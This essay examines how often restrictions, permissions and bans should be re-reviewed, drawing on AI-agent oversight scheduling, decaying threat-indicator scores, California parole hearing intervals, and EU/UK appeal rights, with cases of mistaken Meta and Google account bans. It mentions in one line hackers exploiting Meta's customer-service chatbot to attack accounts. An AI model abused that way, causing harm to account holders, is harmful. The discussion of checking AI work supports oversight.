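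This reasoning applies to decisions that rest on little evidence. A marketplace that restricts a new seller after three sales will learn a lot from the next ten, so it should review the restriction soon and can wait longer between later reviews. But the scheduler received new data at every step, whether or not it recomputed. Nobody regularly receives data about whether an employee still needs the database, so a year without news could mean either that the need hasn't changed or that nobody has checked.

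In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) ask when a person should check an AI agent's work on a long task, given a fixed number of checks. They prove that the gaps between checks should never get shorter as the work goes on, because each later check takes more effort when the reviewer has a longer draft to read. If checking took no effort, the best gaps would be almost equal.

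They tested this on tasks with ten stages and three checks, using language models in place of the human reviewer. The web pages the agent built scored an average of 7.74 out of 10 for quality with checks after stages 1, 3 and 6, 7.56 with nearly even spacing, and 6.58 with all three checks near the end. Its literature reviews scored about 5 under all of these schedules, with differences within the margin of error. Early checks mainly saved reading time.

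This result depends on a feature that most standing decisions lack. Checking an employee's access takes no longer in the third year than in the first, provided the reviewer only has to ask what has changed since the last review. For such decisions, Luo and Ding's mathematics supports roughly equal gaps between reviews. The reason to check early is to catch errors made at the start, which their model does not include.

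Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FastHarness*, set the interval by track record. A robot carries out household and sorting tasks in simulation, and the language model GPT-6 Astra reviews its movements. The system keeps a separate record for each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing. From the reviewed successes and failures it calculates R, a cautious estimate of the success rate that stays low until there are enough results. With n reviewed results, the interval is

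1 + 19 × R² × min(6, n/2),

with the second term rounded down, and the unit is a short burst of movement. Two successes out of two give an interval of 3, and ten out of ten give 50. After an error, the system reviews every movement until it has seen three successes in a row. It also reviews any situation that resembles a remembered error, carries out random audits with a probability of 3%, and sets a limit on how long the robot can act without review, however good its record.

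The reviewer's use of text and image tokens fell by 57% from the first run of each task to the average of the last five, and the time per run fell from 85.5 to 52 minutes. The robot completed 97% of its tasks, compared with 80% for an earlier system that reviewed every movement. The 80% comes from a separate report with only five trials per task, so the reductions in tokens and time are better established than the higher success rate.

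A track record is better evidence about a class of standing decisions than about any one of them. If reviewers have confirmed all of the last 200 suspensions for a certain kind of fraud, the marketplace can review the next ones less often. But if a manager has confirmed one employee's access four times, that is little evidence that the employee still needs it this month. The robot's safeguards (shorter gaps after an error, some random audits and a maximum interval) are worth copying in both cases. A brief check between full reviews, which some parole boards use, also makes a long interval safer.

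A history of reviews that found no change can still justify longer gaps if nobody knew r to begin with. Suppose a company gives its initial guess about a new type of permission the same weight as 1,000 days of observation in which one such permission went stale once. If reviews over the next 1,000 days find no change, the estimate of r falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the best interval grows from 200 days to 283. But this works only if the reviewers would have noticed a change. In one run in which the robot had to fold clothes, GPT-6 Astra reviewed its work 20 times without starting a correction, and the task still failed. When reviewers overlook errors, their reviews record few changes, which lowers the estimate of r and makes later reviews even less frequent.

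### Blocklist entries that lose value with age

Security teams block internet addresses, domain names and files that attackers have used, which they call indicators of compromise. Each block is a restriction, and a large blocklist has far too many entries for people to review one by one. MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share such indicators, therefore gives each entry a score that falls over time. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, give the formula:

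score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

The base score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how far users trust the source. The variable t is the time since anyone last saw the indicator in use, and the score reaches zero when t equals τ. The decay speed δ sets the shape of the curve. If δ is small, the score stays high for most of the period and then drops quickly, while a large δ makes it drop quickly at first. A new sighting restores the base score and resets t to zero. As MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) explains, users can also set a threshold below which indicators count as expired, and filter those out.

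For a malicious file, Iklody and colleagues use a base score of 80, an end time of 60 days and a δ of 0.3, which halves the score after about 49 days. Their other example is the address of a hacked web server whose owner has a week to clean it up. They want this score to halve after 48 hours and choose a δ of 0.55, but with that value their formula takes 115 hours. Halving the score in 48 hours requires a δ of about 1.8, which is close to 1/0.55, so they may have inverted the exponent. If users treat a score below 30 as expired, the address stays on the list for 5.4 days with a δ of 0.55, instead of 3 days with a δ of 1.8.

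Leaving an internet address blocked for extra days can hurt an innocent person. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* that when attackers give up an address, the internet provider may assign it to a legitimate customer, whom the block then cuts off.

No single decay rate suits every indicator. *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025), published by the SANS Institute, compared indicators from three state-linked hacking groups. Half of the domain names used by the Russian group APT29 lasted no more than 40 days, while domain names used by the Chinese group APT10 lasted 591 days on average. The study excluded internet addresses because they changed too quickly. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* cites a study in which 90% of botnet control servers lasted less than five days, and recommends keeping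 an address for about two weeks after the last sighting.

*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) chose how long to monitor an indicator by weighing the daily cost of monitoring against the cost of missing an attack after dropping the indicator too early. In its data, monitoring was not worthwhile if a miss cost less than 2,152 times the daily cost of monitoring. At 10,000 times the daily cost, the best lifetime for an indicator was 248 days. Netresec objects that such comparisons leave out false alarms, which increase as indicators age and make analysts more likely to overlook real attacks. This is a good objection, and the omission is more serious when a team blocks addresses instead of just watching them, because an outdated block can also harm an address's new owner.

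A decaying score is in effect an expiry date that is postponed whenever new evidence arrives, but most entries never receive any. Iklody and colleagues counted 10,219 sightings in a community that had shared more than a million pieces of information, so at least 99% of the pieces had no sightings and their scores depended only on age. Automatic sightings can also mislead. If a blocked address passes to a new owner and the firewall reports every blocked connection as a sighting, customers trying to reach the new owner's website will keep renewing the block.

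The model does not suit the quarantined laptop. If attackers controlled the address on the day the laptop contacted it, the reason for the quarantine still holds after the address drops off the blocklist.

### Estimating how fast decisions go out of date

Appeals are an unreliable source for r, although the marketplace already has the data, because sellers who appeal differ from those who don't. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 suspended sellers appeal and 200 win. At least 2% of the suspensions were then wrong, and 40% of the appeals succeeded, but neither figure is the overall error rate. Sellers may be more likely to appeal if they have strong cases, speak the marketplace's language, or depend on the marketplace for a living. Most appeals also come too early to reveal decisions that go out of date later, and hardly any concern grants.

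A random sample avoids these problems because it includes people who never complain. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company uses random samples to measure its mistaken removals. Staff sample content that Meta has acted on and judge it again. Two people may judge the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. This measures whether the action was right under the rules. To find r, reviewers also have to check the same decisions again later.

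A company could choose 200 permissions at random on the day it grants them, review them carefully within a week and replace any that were wrong from the start with correct ones. If it checks again 60 days later and 12 are out of date, r is about 12/(200 × 60), or 0.001 per day. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.0005 and 0.00175. The best interval for the less sensitive system would then be between roughly 150 and 280 days. A 200-day interval would still cost at most about 6% more than the best one, so a small sample is enough.

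The early review has to be careful, or errors from the start will look like later changes. The company also needs separate samples for different kinds of decision, and a new sample if the deciding model drifts. For a company with no estimate, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that minimises the cost in the worst case. But reviewing 200 permissions twice, at $40 a review, costs only $16,000 and removes most of the uncertainty.

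### Evidence that a restriction prevents

Random reviews work less well for restrictions. A suspended seller makes no new sales that could show whether they now deal honestly. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, where only some of the possible decisions reveal the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the standard examples. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only by hiring them. A court that denies bail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

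Retraining on the visible outcomes can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a simple case, which is easiest to picture as lending. There are two groups of applicants, and everyone in both would repay. The model initially favours the smaller group, a tenth of the applicants, and lends only to them. Retraining on these repaid loans strengthens that preference as far as the model's settings allow, which lowers its estimate for the other 90% even though it has no repayment data on them. The model ends up as far as possible from the one that full information would produce.

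Standard statistical corrections give more weight to the visible cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that these corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. If the marketplace suspends every seller of a certain kind, for example, no visible cases resemble the missing ones. Correction is harder still when the decision-maker also relied on something unrecorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that unrecorded information played no part and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision. Without those assumptions, it can give only a range, and only for certain ways of counting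 errors.

A random review can still correct many restrictions, because the evidence often already exists. A reviewer can look at the photograph of the sandals again, ask for an invoice or check whether the marketplace now allows used cosmetics. The reviewer can't see how the seller would behave after coming back. Suppose the marketplace reviews 100 suspensions, can settle only 80, and finds that 8 of those were wrong. It should not assume that the other 20 were right, so the share of wrong suspensions in the whole sample lies between 8% and 28%. Valdrighi and colleagues use a similar idea when they train a lending model. They assume a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants and prepare for the worst case within it. In their simulations, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained on everybody's outcomes.

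To narrow the range, the marketplace has to let some suspended sellers back. It could choose 50 at random from those who can do little damage and let them trade for two months. Staff would check each listing before it appears, and the marketplace would hold the money until the buyer confirms that the goods are genuine. If 45 of the 50 trade honestly, most suspensions of that kind are probably no longer needed, and the marketplace can lift the rest on the same terms. The trial would exclude sellers who took money from dozens of buyers and sent nothing, so the marketplace would not learn how many of them have changed.

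## Parole boards: long intervals with a short check in between

Parole is the supervised release of a prisoner before the end of a sentence. In California, someone serving a life sentence with the possibility of parole must first serve a minimum term. A year before that term ends, a panel of at least two members of the state's Board of Parole Hearings holds a hearing, where the prisoner can speak and have a lawyer. *In re Vicks* (2013), a California Supreme Court decision, explains that the panel must set a release date unless it finds that public safety requires more time in prison. Since 2008, a denial has required evidence that the prisoner is dangerous now, however terrible the crime. If the panel denies parole, it decides how long the prisoner waits for the next hearing.

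A parole denial is a restriction with a review date, and it continues by default, so if illness or anything else delays the hearing, the prisoner stays in prison. Mistakes are serious either way, since a wrongly released prisoner may attack someone and a wrongly denied one loses years of freedom.

In other American states, the wait after a denial ranges from one year to as many as five or ten, according to Laugalis, Kokkalera and Wronski (2024) in *Examining Parole Decision-Making Pre- and Post-COVID-19*. They are surprised that researchers have studied these waits so little, as they help determine how long people spend in prison. California has tried both short and long intervals, and for some prisoners it now combines a long interval with a quick check partway through.

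### From yearly hearings to a fifteen-year default

From 1977, California law entitled these prisoners to a hearing every year. Between 1981 and 1994, the legislature gradually allowed longer waits, until a denial could last one to five years for murder and one or two years for other offences. One year was still the default, and the board could choose a longer wait only if it found that it was not reasonable to expect parole sooner. When it chose five years, a deputy commissioner had to read the prisoner's file within three years and could order an earlier hearing.

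In November 2008, California voters approved Proposition 9, known as Marsy's Law. The board previously had to justify a long wait after a denial, but the default is now 15 years and the board has to justify anything shorter. It can choose 10 years only if there is clear and convincing evidence that safety does not require a longer wait. If there is equally strong evidence that 7 years is enough, it can choose 3, 5 or 7.

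Most prisoners do not get the 15-year default. In *Gilman v. Brown* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California reported that about 48% of denials in 2009 and 2010 were for three years, the new minimum. But the average wait rose from 2.3 years in 2007–08 to 4.84 years in 2009 and stayed between 4.4 and 5.1 years through 2012.

Richardson (2011), in *Impact of Marsy's Law on Parole in California*, analysed 211 randomly selected hearing transcripts from before and after the change and found the time between hearings had nearly doubled. The court's figures, which cover thousands of hearings, suggest it slightly more than doubled. Richardson could not tell whether victims took part more often, which was one of the law's aims. A longer wait between hearings does not prove that anyone spent longer in prison, because an earlier hearing might have ended in another denial.

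### Two ways to get an earlier hearing

At any time after a denial, a prisoner can file a first petition to advance the next hearing to an earlier date. If the board rejects the petition, or holds the early hearing and denies parole again, the prisoner must wait three years before filing another.

An administrative review is done on paper about a year after the hearing, and the prisoner does not have to request it. According to *Advancing a Person's Next Parole Suitability Hearing Date*, a guide from the state's prison department (CDCR), the review covers people with a three-year denial whose latest psychological assessment rates their risk of violence as low or moderate. The department's *Parole Grant Trends for Long-Term Offenders* adds that they must have had no serious rule violation or new conviction since the hearing.

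In both cases a deputy commissioner reads the prison records, the last decision and any statements from victims or prosecutors. The deputy commissioner can shorten the wait if changed circumstances or new information make it reasonably likely that public safety does not require the rest of it. A successful petition usually leads to a hearing within four to six months, though it may only shorten the denial, for example from five years to three. A successful paper review moves the hearing to about 16 to 18 months after the last one, instead of 36. The deputy commissioner decides only the hearing date, and a panel still decides whether to grant parole.

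The figures for 2025 come from the Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026), and those for 2019 from CDCR.

| Route and year | Reviewed on the merits | Hearing brought forward | Share of resulting hearings that granted parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review, 2019 | 925 | 694 (75%) | 51% |
| Paper review, 2025 | 1,547 | 648 (42%) | 30% |
| Petition, 2019 | 479 | 323 (67%) | 37% |
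| Petition, 2025 | 418 | 170 (41%) | 22% |

### Why the grant rates do not measure the screen

The board granted parole at 24% of all the hearings it held in 2025. The grant rates after paper reviews and petitions probably have a different denominator, so comparing them directly with that figure may not show that the paper review picks out suitable prisoners slightly better than chance and petitions slightly worse. For all hearings held, grants and denials add up to 100%. After paper reviews, 30% of hearings ended in a grant and 47% in a denial. After petitions, the figures were 22% and 55%, so in both cases 23% of hearings had neither outcome. Presumably the prisoner waived these hearings or they did not go ahead for some other reason. If so, panels granted parole in about 39% of the cases they decided after a paper review and 29% after a petition.

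Even with the right denominators, the comparison would be unfair, because the paper review starts with a lower-risk group. In 2025, panels granted parole at 53% of hearings for people rated low risk, 25% for moderate risk and 1% for high risk. The board's psychologists rated 7% of the people they assessed that year as low risk, 60% as moderate and 33% as high. With that mix, the grant rate would be about 19% for everyone and 28% without the high-risk group. So even a screen that chose at random among low- and moderate-risk prisoners would appear to work. But everyone in the paper review has recently failed to get parole, which should lower their chances.

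The figures also leave out the prisoners whom the screen rejected. In 2025, deputy commissioners left the hearing date unchanged in 878 paper reviews, and nobody knows how many of those prisoners a panel would have released, which is another case of the selective-labels problem. Their regular hearings may not show this, because the prisoners may have changed by the time those hearings take place about two years later. To measure what the screen misses, the board could give 100 of these prisoners, chosen at random, an early hearing.

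A denial at an early hearing does not necessarily mean that the deputy commissioner made a mistake. The test is a reasonable likelihood of release, which a 30% chance may well satisfy. The panel can also be wrong, and different panels may judge the same person differently.

The changes since 2019 suggest that the grant rates partly reflect the panels. The grant rate after paper reviews fell from 51% to 30%. If deputy commissioners had only become stricter, it should have risen, because the cases they let through would have been stronger. The board's grant rate for all hearings also fell, from 31% in 2024 to 24% in 2025. Panels may have become less willing to release people, or the prisoners before them may have been weaker candidates. Either could lower the grant rate after a screen even if the screen works as well as before.

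### The case for long intervals

Most parole hearings end in denial, and each one can be painful for the victim's family. The murdered woman's mother had a heart attack at the killer's first parole hearing. The text of Proposition 9 also includes the complaint that two followers of the cult leader Charles Manson had 38 hearings between them in 30 years. Longer intervals spare families some of this distress and save the state the cost of hearings with no realistic chance of success.

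Long intervals may even help some prisoners. After Georgia lengthened its maximum interval from three years to eight, the US Supreme Court reasoned that fewer routine hearings would let the parole board concentrate on people with a good chance of release, some of whom might then get out sooner. California's paper review follows the same idea.

Prisoners often think a hearing is premature. Of the 7,882 hearings scheduled for 2025, they waived 2,181, and in another 598 cases they agreed that they were not yet suitable for parole. This is weaker evidence for long intervals than it seems, because a denial now means a wait of at least three years unless one of the early routes succeeds. Someone who is nearly ready may prefer to postpone the hearing rather than risk a denial, so a long minimum interval can delay the first real review as well as the next one.

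Bringing hearings forward takes away some of the benefit to families. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2232* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes the bill's sponsor as complaining that early hearings force victims to relive traumatic events sooner than they expected. Registered families get another letter and another invitation to comment even when a paper review changes nothing. The bill would require the board to publish yearly data on early hearings and record its reasons for each decision to advance a date or leave it unchanged. That would help both victims and prisoners, who have an interest in knowing why a date moved.

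### The case against them

A longer interval prolongs a denial that was mistaken or has gone out of date, for example because the prisoner has completed treatment. Of 6,220 people released on parole from life sentences between mid-2011 and mid-2020, only 2.7% had a new conviction within three years, and 0.5% had one for a serious crime against a person. These figures don't measure how common mistaken or outdated denials are, because the board can't observe how the people it kept in prison would have behaved.

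In *Gilman*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California tried to identify whose release Marsy's Law was delaying. About two-thirds of denials in 2007–08 had been for one or two years. Under the old law, a short denial implied that the board thought parole was a reasonable prospect within that time. Marsy's Law made those prisoners wait at least three years. The judge concluded that the law created a significant risk of longer imprisonment and that applying it to people whose crimes predated it was unconstitutional.

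In *Gilman v. Brown* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. It held that the judge had relied mainly on speculation and inference, and lacked concrete evidence that petitions failed to make up for the longer waits. The ruling settled the constitutional claim but did not establish that petitions worked.

Michael Vicks had made a similar challenge in the state courts. He was serving a life sentence for kidnappings, robberies and rapes committed in 1983. At his first parole hearing, in 2009, the panel praised his progress in prison but denied parole for five years. The law in force when he committed the crimes would have allowed a wait of at most two years.

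The Supreme Court of California rejected Vicks's claim that the new intervals created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. It described Marsy's Law as a "wait and see" approach. The old law scheduled early hearings for people who might be ready for parole by then, while the new one allows an early hearing once there is reason to think someone is ready. The board could order a staff review at any time, and Vicks could file his first petition immediately. The court also thought that most of the relevant facts, such as the crime and the prisoner's record, change slowly or not at all. It replied to Richardson's study that longer waits did not show that the board was refusing hearings to people who were likely to be suitable.

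A lower court had objected that the board had no practical way to learn of new facts on its own. The Supreme Court answered that a challenge to a law's wording depends on what the law permits, and declined to examine evidence of how the board treated prisoners in general. Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but called the possible safeguards "highly speculative". The state's lawyer had told the court she knew of no policy or practice of using them. According to CDCR, the board set up its paper reviews soon after the ruling, along with a fuller process for petitions.

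To petition, prisoners still have to notice the relevant change and describe it from inside a prison, with supporting documents such as job offers or training certificates. The paper review removes this burden only for people with three-year denials. Someone with a 15-year denial gets no automatic check, although a mistake there can last longest. Someone whom a psychologist wrongly rated as high risk doesn't get one either. Finding errors in the evidence may take a separate search, as it did when California discovered that some prisoners' drug tests might be wrong.

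Which prisoners qualify for a check also depends partly on chance. In *Rebutting the presumption*, Friedman found that California's commissioners sometimes let factors outside the law influence the length of a denial, so similar prisoners could get different waits. Laugalis and colleagues studied another state's decisions on life sentences from 2017 to 2022 and found that hearings after the COVID-19 pandemic began were no more likely to end in release, but the waits after a denial were shorter. If the length of a denial decides who gets a check, it is risky to treat that length as a precise measure of how long someone needs to stay in prison.

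### Adding a short check to suspensions

A marketplace could use the same two-stage design for its suspended sellers. Suppose 1,000 sellers are suspended and 100 of the suspensions should end. A full review costs $40 and is always correct, while a quick check of the file costs $4. The check sends 80 of the 100 suspensions that should end to full review, along with 135 of the other 900. The marketplace then pays $12,600 for 1,000 checks and 215 full reviews, and lifts 80 suspensions. Reviewing every seller in full would lift all 100 but cost $40,000, enough to run the two-stage process three times.

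Since the quick check can't lift a suspension, a false alarm costs only the $40 for an unnecessary full review. If the next full review is six months away and a suspended seller loses $600 a month, a missed case costs the seller $3,600. Passing a case on is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the suspension should end is above about 1%. The marketplace should set a much lower bar than California's reasonable likelihood, because its full review is much cheaper than a parole hearing.

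The short check should also include the cases that California leaves out. If the model that suspends sellers also rates their risk, and only low-risk sellers get a check, the sellers it has misjudged most badly will wait longest. Full reviews of a random sample can show what the check misses. In the example, the check leaves 785 suspensions in place, 20 of them wrongly, and a random sample of 200 would find about five of those errors. California's figures lack this kind of evidence.

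The reviewer also needs new information at each check. A prison keeps records of a prisoner's behaviour, work and classes, so a deputy commissioner has a year of new evidence to read. A suspended seller's file may contain nothing new, so the reviewer should also consider rule changes and ask the seller for any missing evidence.

California's stated test for reopening a case is also worth adapting. The prisoner must show something new that could plausibly change the outcome, which is less than they would have to show to get parole. With a similar test, sellers would know what to send, and staff could quickly turn down requests that only repeat the last one. Marketplaces have little reason to copy the three-year limit on petitions, which saves hearings and spares victims, because their staff can read a new invoice in minutes.

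The parole test has a more serious weakness when a prisoner disputes the original facts. Vicks said he was innocent and had only come into possession of some of the victims' purses. The board accepted the facts established at trial, and the commissioners said their biggest concern was his limited insight into what he had done. The board is not allowed to demand a confession, but it can consider a prisoner's attitude to the crime. It uses the hearing to judge whether a guilty person has changed, so an innocent prisoner can struggle to give a satisfactory answer.

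The seller of the genuine sandals has the same difficulty, but never had a trial. The sandals were always genuine, so reviewers who consider only what has changed would reject the seller every time. The marketplace needs to allow a case to reopen because the original decision was wrong, even if the only evidence is the original photograph and a good explanation of what the model misread. Somebody should also settle the disputed fact before any long interval begins. A parole board can wait years between hearings partly because a court has already examined the evidence of guilt, while a model may have suspended the seller in seconds.

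The passage of time also matters differently in parole cases. The California court counted it as a possible change in circumstances because people mature in prison, but it doesn't help establish whether a pair of sandals is genuine.

Parole is a better model for suspensions over conduct that the seller admits. If a seller repeatedly shipped orders weeks late, the marketplace has to judge whether it would happen again. A new courier contract or a smaller range of goods would be relevant evidence. The marketplace could do a quick check after one month to decide whether to bring forward a full review due at six months.

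## Appeals: review at the request of the person affected

A California prisoner who has been denied parole for a long period has to file a petition to get an earlier hearing. People restricted by an automated system also usually have to ask before anyone looks at their case again. European and British law gives many of them a right to ask, but a request may achieve little, as several people who lost their online accounts in 2026 discovered.

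### What the law guarantees

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The organisation has a month to respond and can take two more if necessary. De Bellis explains in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a comparison of eleven legal systems, that Italy's highest administrative court built on Article 22 when it recognised a right to human involvement in automated decisions by public authorities.

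The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision solely by automated means must inform the person, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention if they request it. In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance on these duties for automated decision-making (ADM). The time limits are again one month, plus two more for complex or repeated requests. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should consider both the original data and any new evidence from the person.

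According to the ICO, spot checks do not satisfy the duty to provide human intervention, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise check one suspension in a hundred and refuse to look at the rest. Spot checks can still find mistakes that affect people who never complain, but the safeguards don't require them.

The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) has more detailed rules for online platforms, though it exempts most small ones from the complaint duties. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to give reasons, including whether it used automation and, where relevant, how long the restriction will last. Under Article 20, the person then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform has no fixed deadline to answer, but qualified staff must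 supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't rely on automation alone.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide and can extend this to 180 in highly complex cases. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but users can also go to court. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content and then suspend them "for a reasonable period of time". These suspensions therefore have to end, but platforms can also permanently close accounts for breaking their own terms.

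None of these rules requires a platform to re-review individual restrictions periodically. The closest equivalents in the Digital Services Act concern what sellers are allowed to do. Under Article 30, if a marketplace has reason to believe that a trader's address or payment details are out of date, it must ask the trader to correct them and, if the trader does not, suspend the trader until it does. Article 31 requires marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether goods already on sale appear in official databases of illegal products. Certification of the outside dispute bodies expires after at most five years, but the Act sets no expiry date for a seller's permanent ban.

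The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data up to date where necessary. This may help someone whose suspension is based on outdated information, but the requirement doesn't set a date for checking. German benefit offices have a stronger duty than any of these rules impose on platforms, because they must check on their own initiative whether a lasting decision still holds.

### The Meta bans

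In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take over more decisions about which accounts break its rules, and more of the appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. Constantin, drawing on a New York Times report, describes what happened to Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. That March, Meta notified her that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts, where the business had nearly a million followers, for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal. It told her that it would permanently delete all her data and that she could not request another review.

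Under the Digital Services Act, a user in Portugal can still go to an outside dispute body or a court after a refusal like this. But someone who reads that no further review is possible may well give up.

More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the Times had raised with the company. Roberts's figures are a reasonable answer to the charge that AI moderates worse than people, and five accounts chosen by journalists can't establish an error rate. But by Meta's own figures, the newer tools would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 made by human staff, and the people affected need an appeal that works. So do the people banned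 by the older tools, because replacing those tools doesn't by itself reverse their bans.

凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Times report, gives the results of Meta's investigation. Two of the five bans, including the Hansons', were mistakes, and one was valid. In the other two cases, hackers had taken over the accounts. Meta maintained that these bans were correct because the hackers had broken its rules on child safety, but it restored both accounts.

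One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Shortly before banning the account in 2025, Meta warned the group's head, Athenia Rodney, who lived in Atlanta, of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. She changed her password, but six of her accounts stayed banned. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. Meanwhile, sponsors who looked up the 17-year-old group found a page with 500 followers and suspected it was fake.

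If the ban was correct, as Meta says, it became outdated once the hackers no longer controlled the accounts. A reviewer who asked only whether the account had broken the rules would have to answer yes, however many times Rodney appealed. A reviewer who applied the German agency's test, whether Meta would ban the account today, would have reached the right answer.

Some users get no appeal. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* reported in October that Meta had permanently disabled Jasmine Ault's Facebook and Instagram accounts, which held 20 years of personal data. She could reach only AI chatbots, and Meta's AI closed her case without letting her appeal.

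### The Google ban

On 28 November 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. The notice alleged that someone, perhaps a bot, had created or used it alongside other accounts to violate Google's policies. It also warned that Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027, according to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026). *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the usual wait at a year after an account is disabled, so the date is a little odd unless the suspension began in October.

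Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised a fix, and Dunnagan had the account back within a day. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google then called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. Dunnagan said that starting a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off the fraud detection. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was looking at how to handle such cases better, according to *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (IANS, 2026).

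Google also expanded verification by text message from 1 December, so that more users can unlock their accounts themselves. This should help when the only doubt is whether the real owner is logging in, but it won't settle a dispute over what the owner posted. Sharma points out that most people in Dunnagan's position have only the appeal form.

### Decisions that appeals do not reach

Better appeals would have helped Hanson and Ault, but even a good appeal system leaves many outdated decisions in place. Most appeals examine whether the original decision was right. Dutch tax law is an exception. Taxpayers there must object to the tax authority before going to court, and De Bellis explains that the authority then reviews the case afresh on the current facts. A platform could use the same test in its appeals, which would catch suspensions that are already outdated but not those that become outdated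 after the appeal.

Time limits on appeals exclude many suspensions that go out of date later. If suspensions go out of date at a rate of 0.001 per day, about 17% do so within six months and another 35% by the end of the second year. A platform that accepts complaints for only the six months that EU law requires would therefore miss about two-thirds of the suspensions that go out of date within two years. These include the suspension of the seller who offered used cosmetics, since the marketplace changed its rule a year later. A seller who appealed in the first week may already have used their only appeal.

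Appeals also depend on the person noticing the decision. Dunnagan found the problem because he had started using a secondary account again after a long time away from it. Someone who opens an account of old family photos every other year could miss both the suspension and the deletion. People who do notice may not complain, for the same reasons that make appeals a poor guide to the overall error rate.

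There is rarely anyone to appeal against an unneeded grant of permission. The Digital Services Act partly solves this problem for public content by letting a person who reports a listing complain if the platform leaves it up. For example, a shoe company can challenge a marketplace's decision to leave up a listing for counterfeit sandals. But no outsider can see a contractor's leftover access to a customer database, so no outsider can challenge it.

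A successful appeal may settle only one of several decisions. Meta restored the account of Roberto Suarez, an Instagram influencer with more than 500,000 followers, then suspended it again for alleged copyright violations and restored it again after the Times asked about it. Ed Andersen, a developer, complained that a freeze on his Google payments account had stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators. When one restriction leads to others and the first turns out to be a mistake, the company needs to reopen the others too, without waiting for a separate appeal against each.

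### How many times someone can appeal

Platforms have good reasons to limit appeals. If 5,000 suspended sellers appeal every month and each review costs $40, the marketplace spends $200,000 a month on first appeals alone. Repeat appeals from fraudsters also delay the review of honest sellers' appeals. In the EU, complaints to the platform must be free, and the outside dispute body can charge users at most a nominal fee, so fees do little to discourage hopeless cases. Easy account recovery can also help criminals. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

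Unlimited appeals also help people who should stay suspended. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a review has a 70% chance of lifting a wrongful suspension and a 5% chance of lifting a correct one. If each review is independent, repeated appeals raise these chances as follows.

| Number of appeals allowed | Wrongful suspension lifted | Correct suspension lifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
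| 2 | 91% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 14% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 40% |

A second appeal helps honest sellers a good deal, but by the tenth, nearly all the benefit goes to fraudsters. In practice, reviews of the same file are not independent, so each group's chance of success would rise more slowly with repeated appeals. Repeating an identical appeal is therefore also less useful to an honest seller.

The marketplace should therefore limit repeated appeals on the same evidence, perhaps to two, but accept another when something relevant has changed. A new invoice, a relaxed rule or proof that a hacker has lost control of the account should be enough. Fraudsters will invent evidence, and invoices are easy to fake, so staff may have to confirm them with the supplier. Checking an invoice still takes less work than fully reviewing every repeated complaint.

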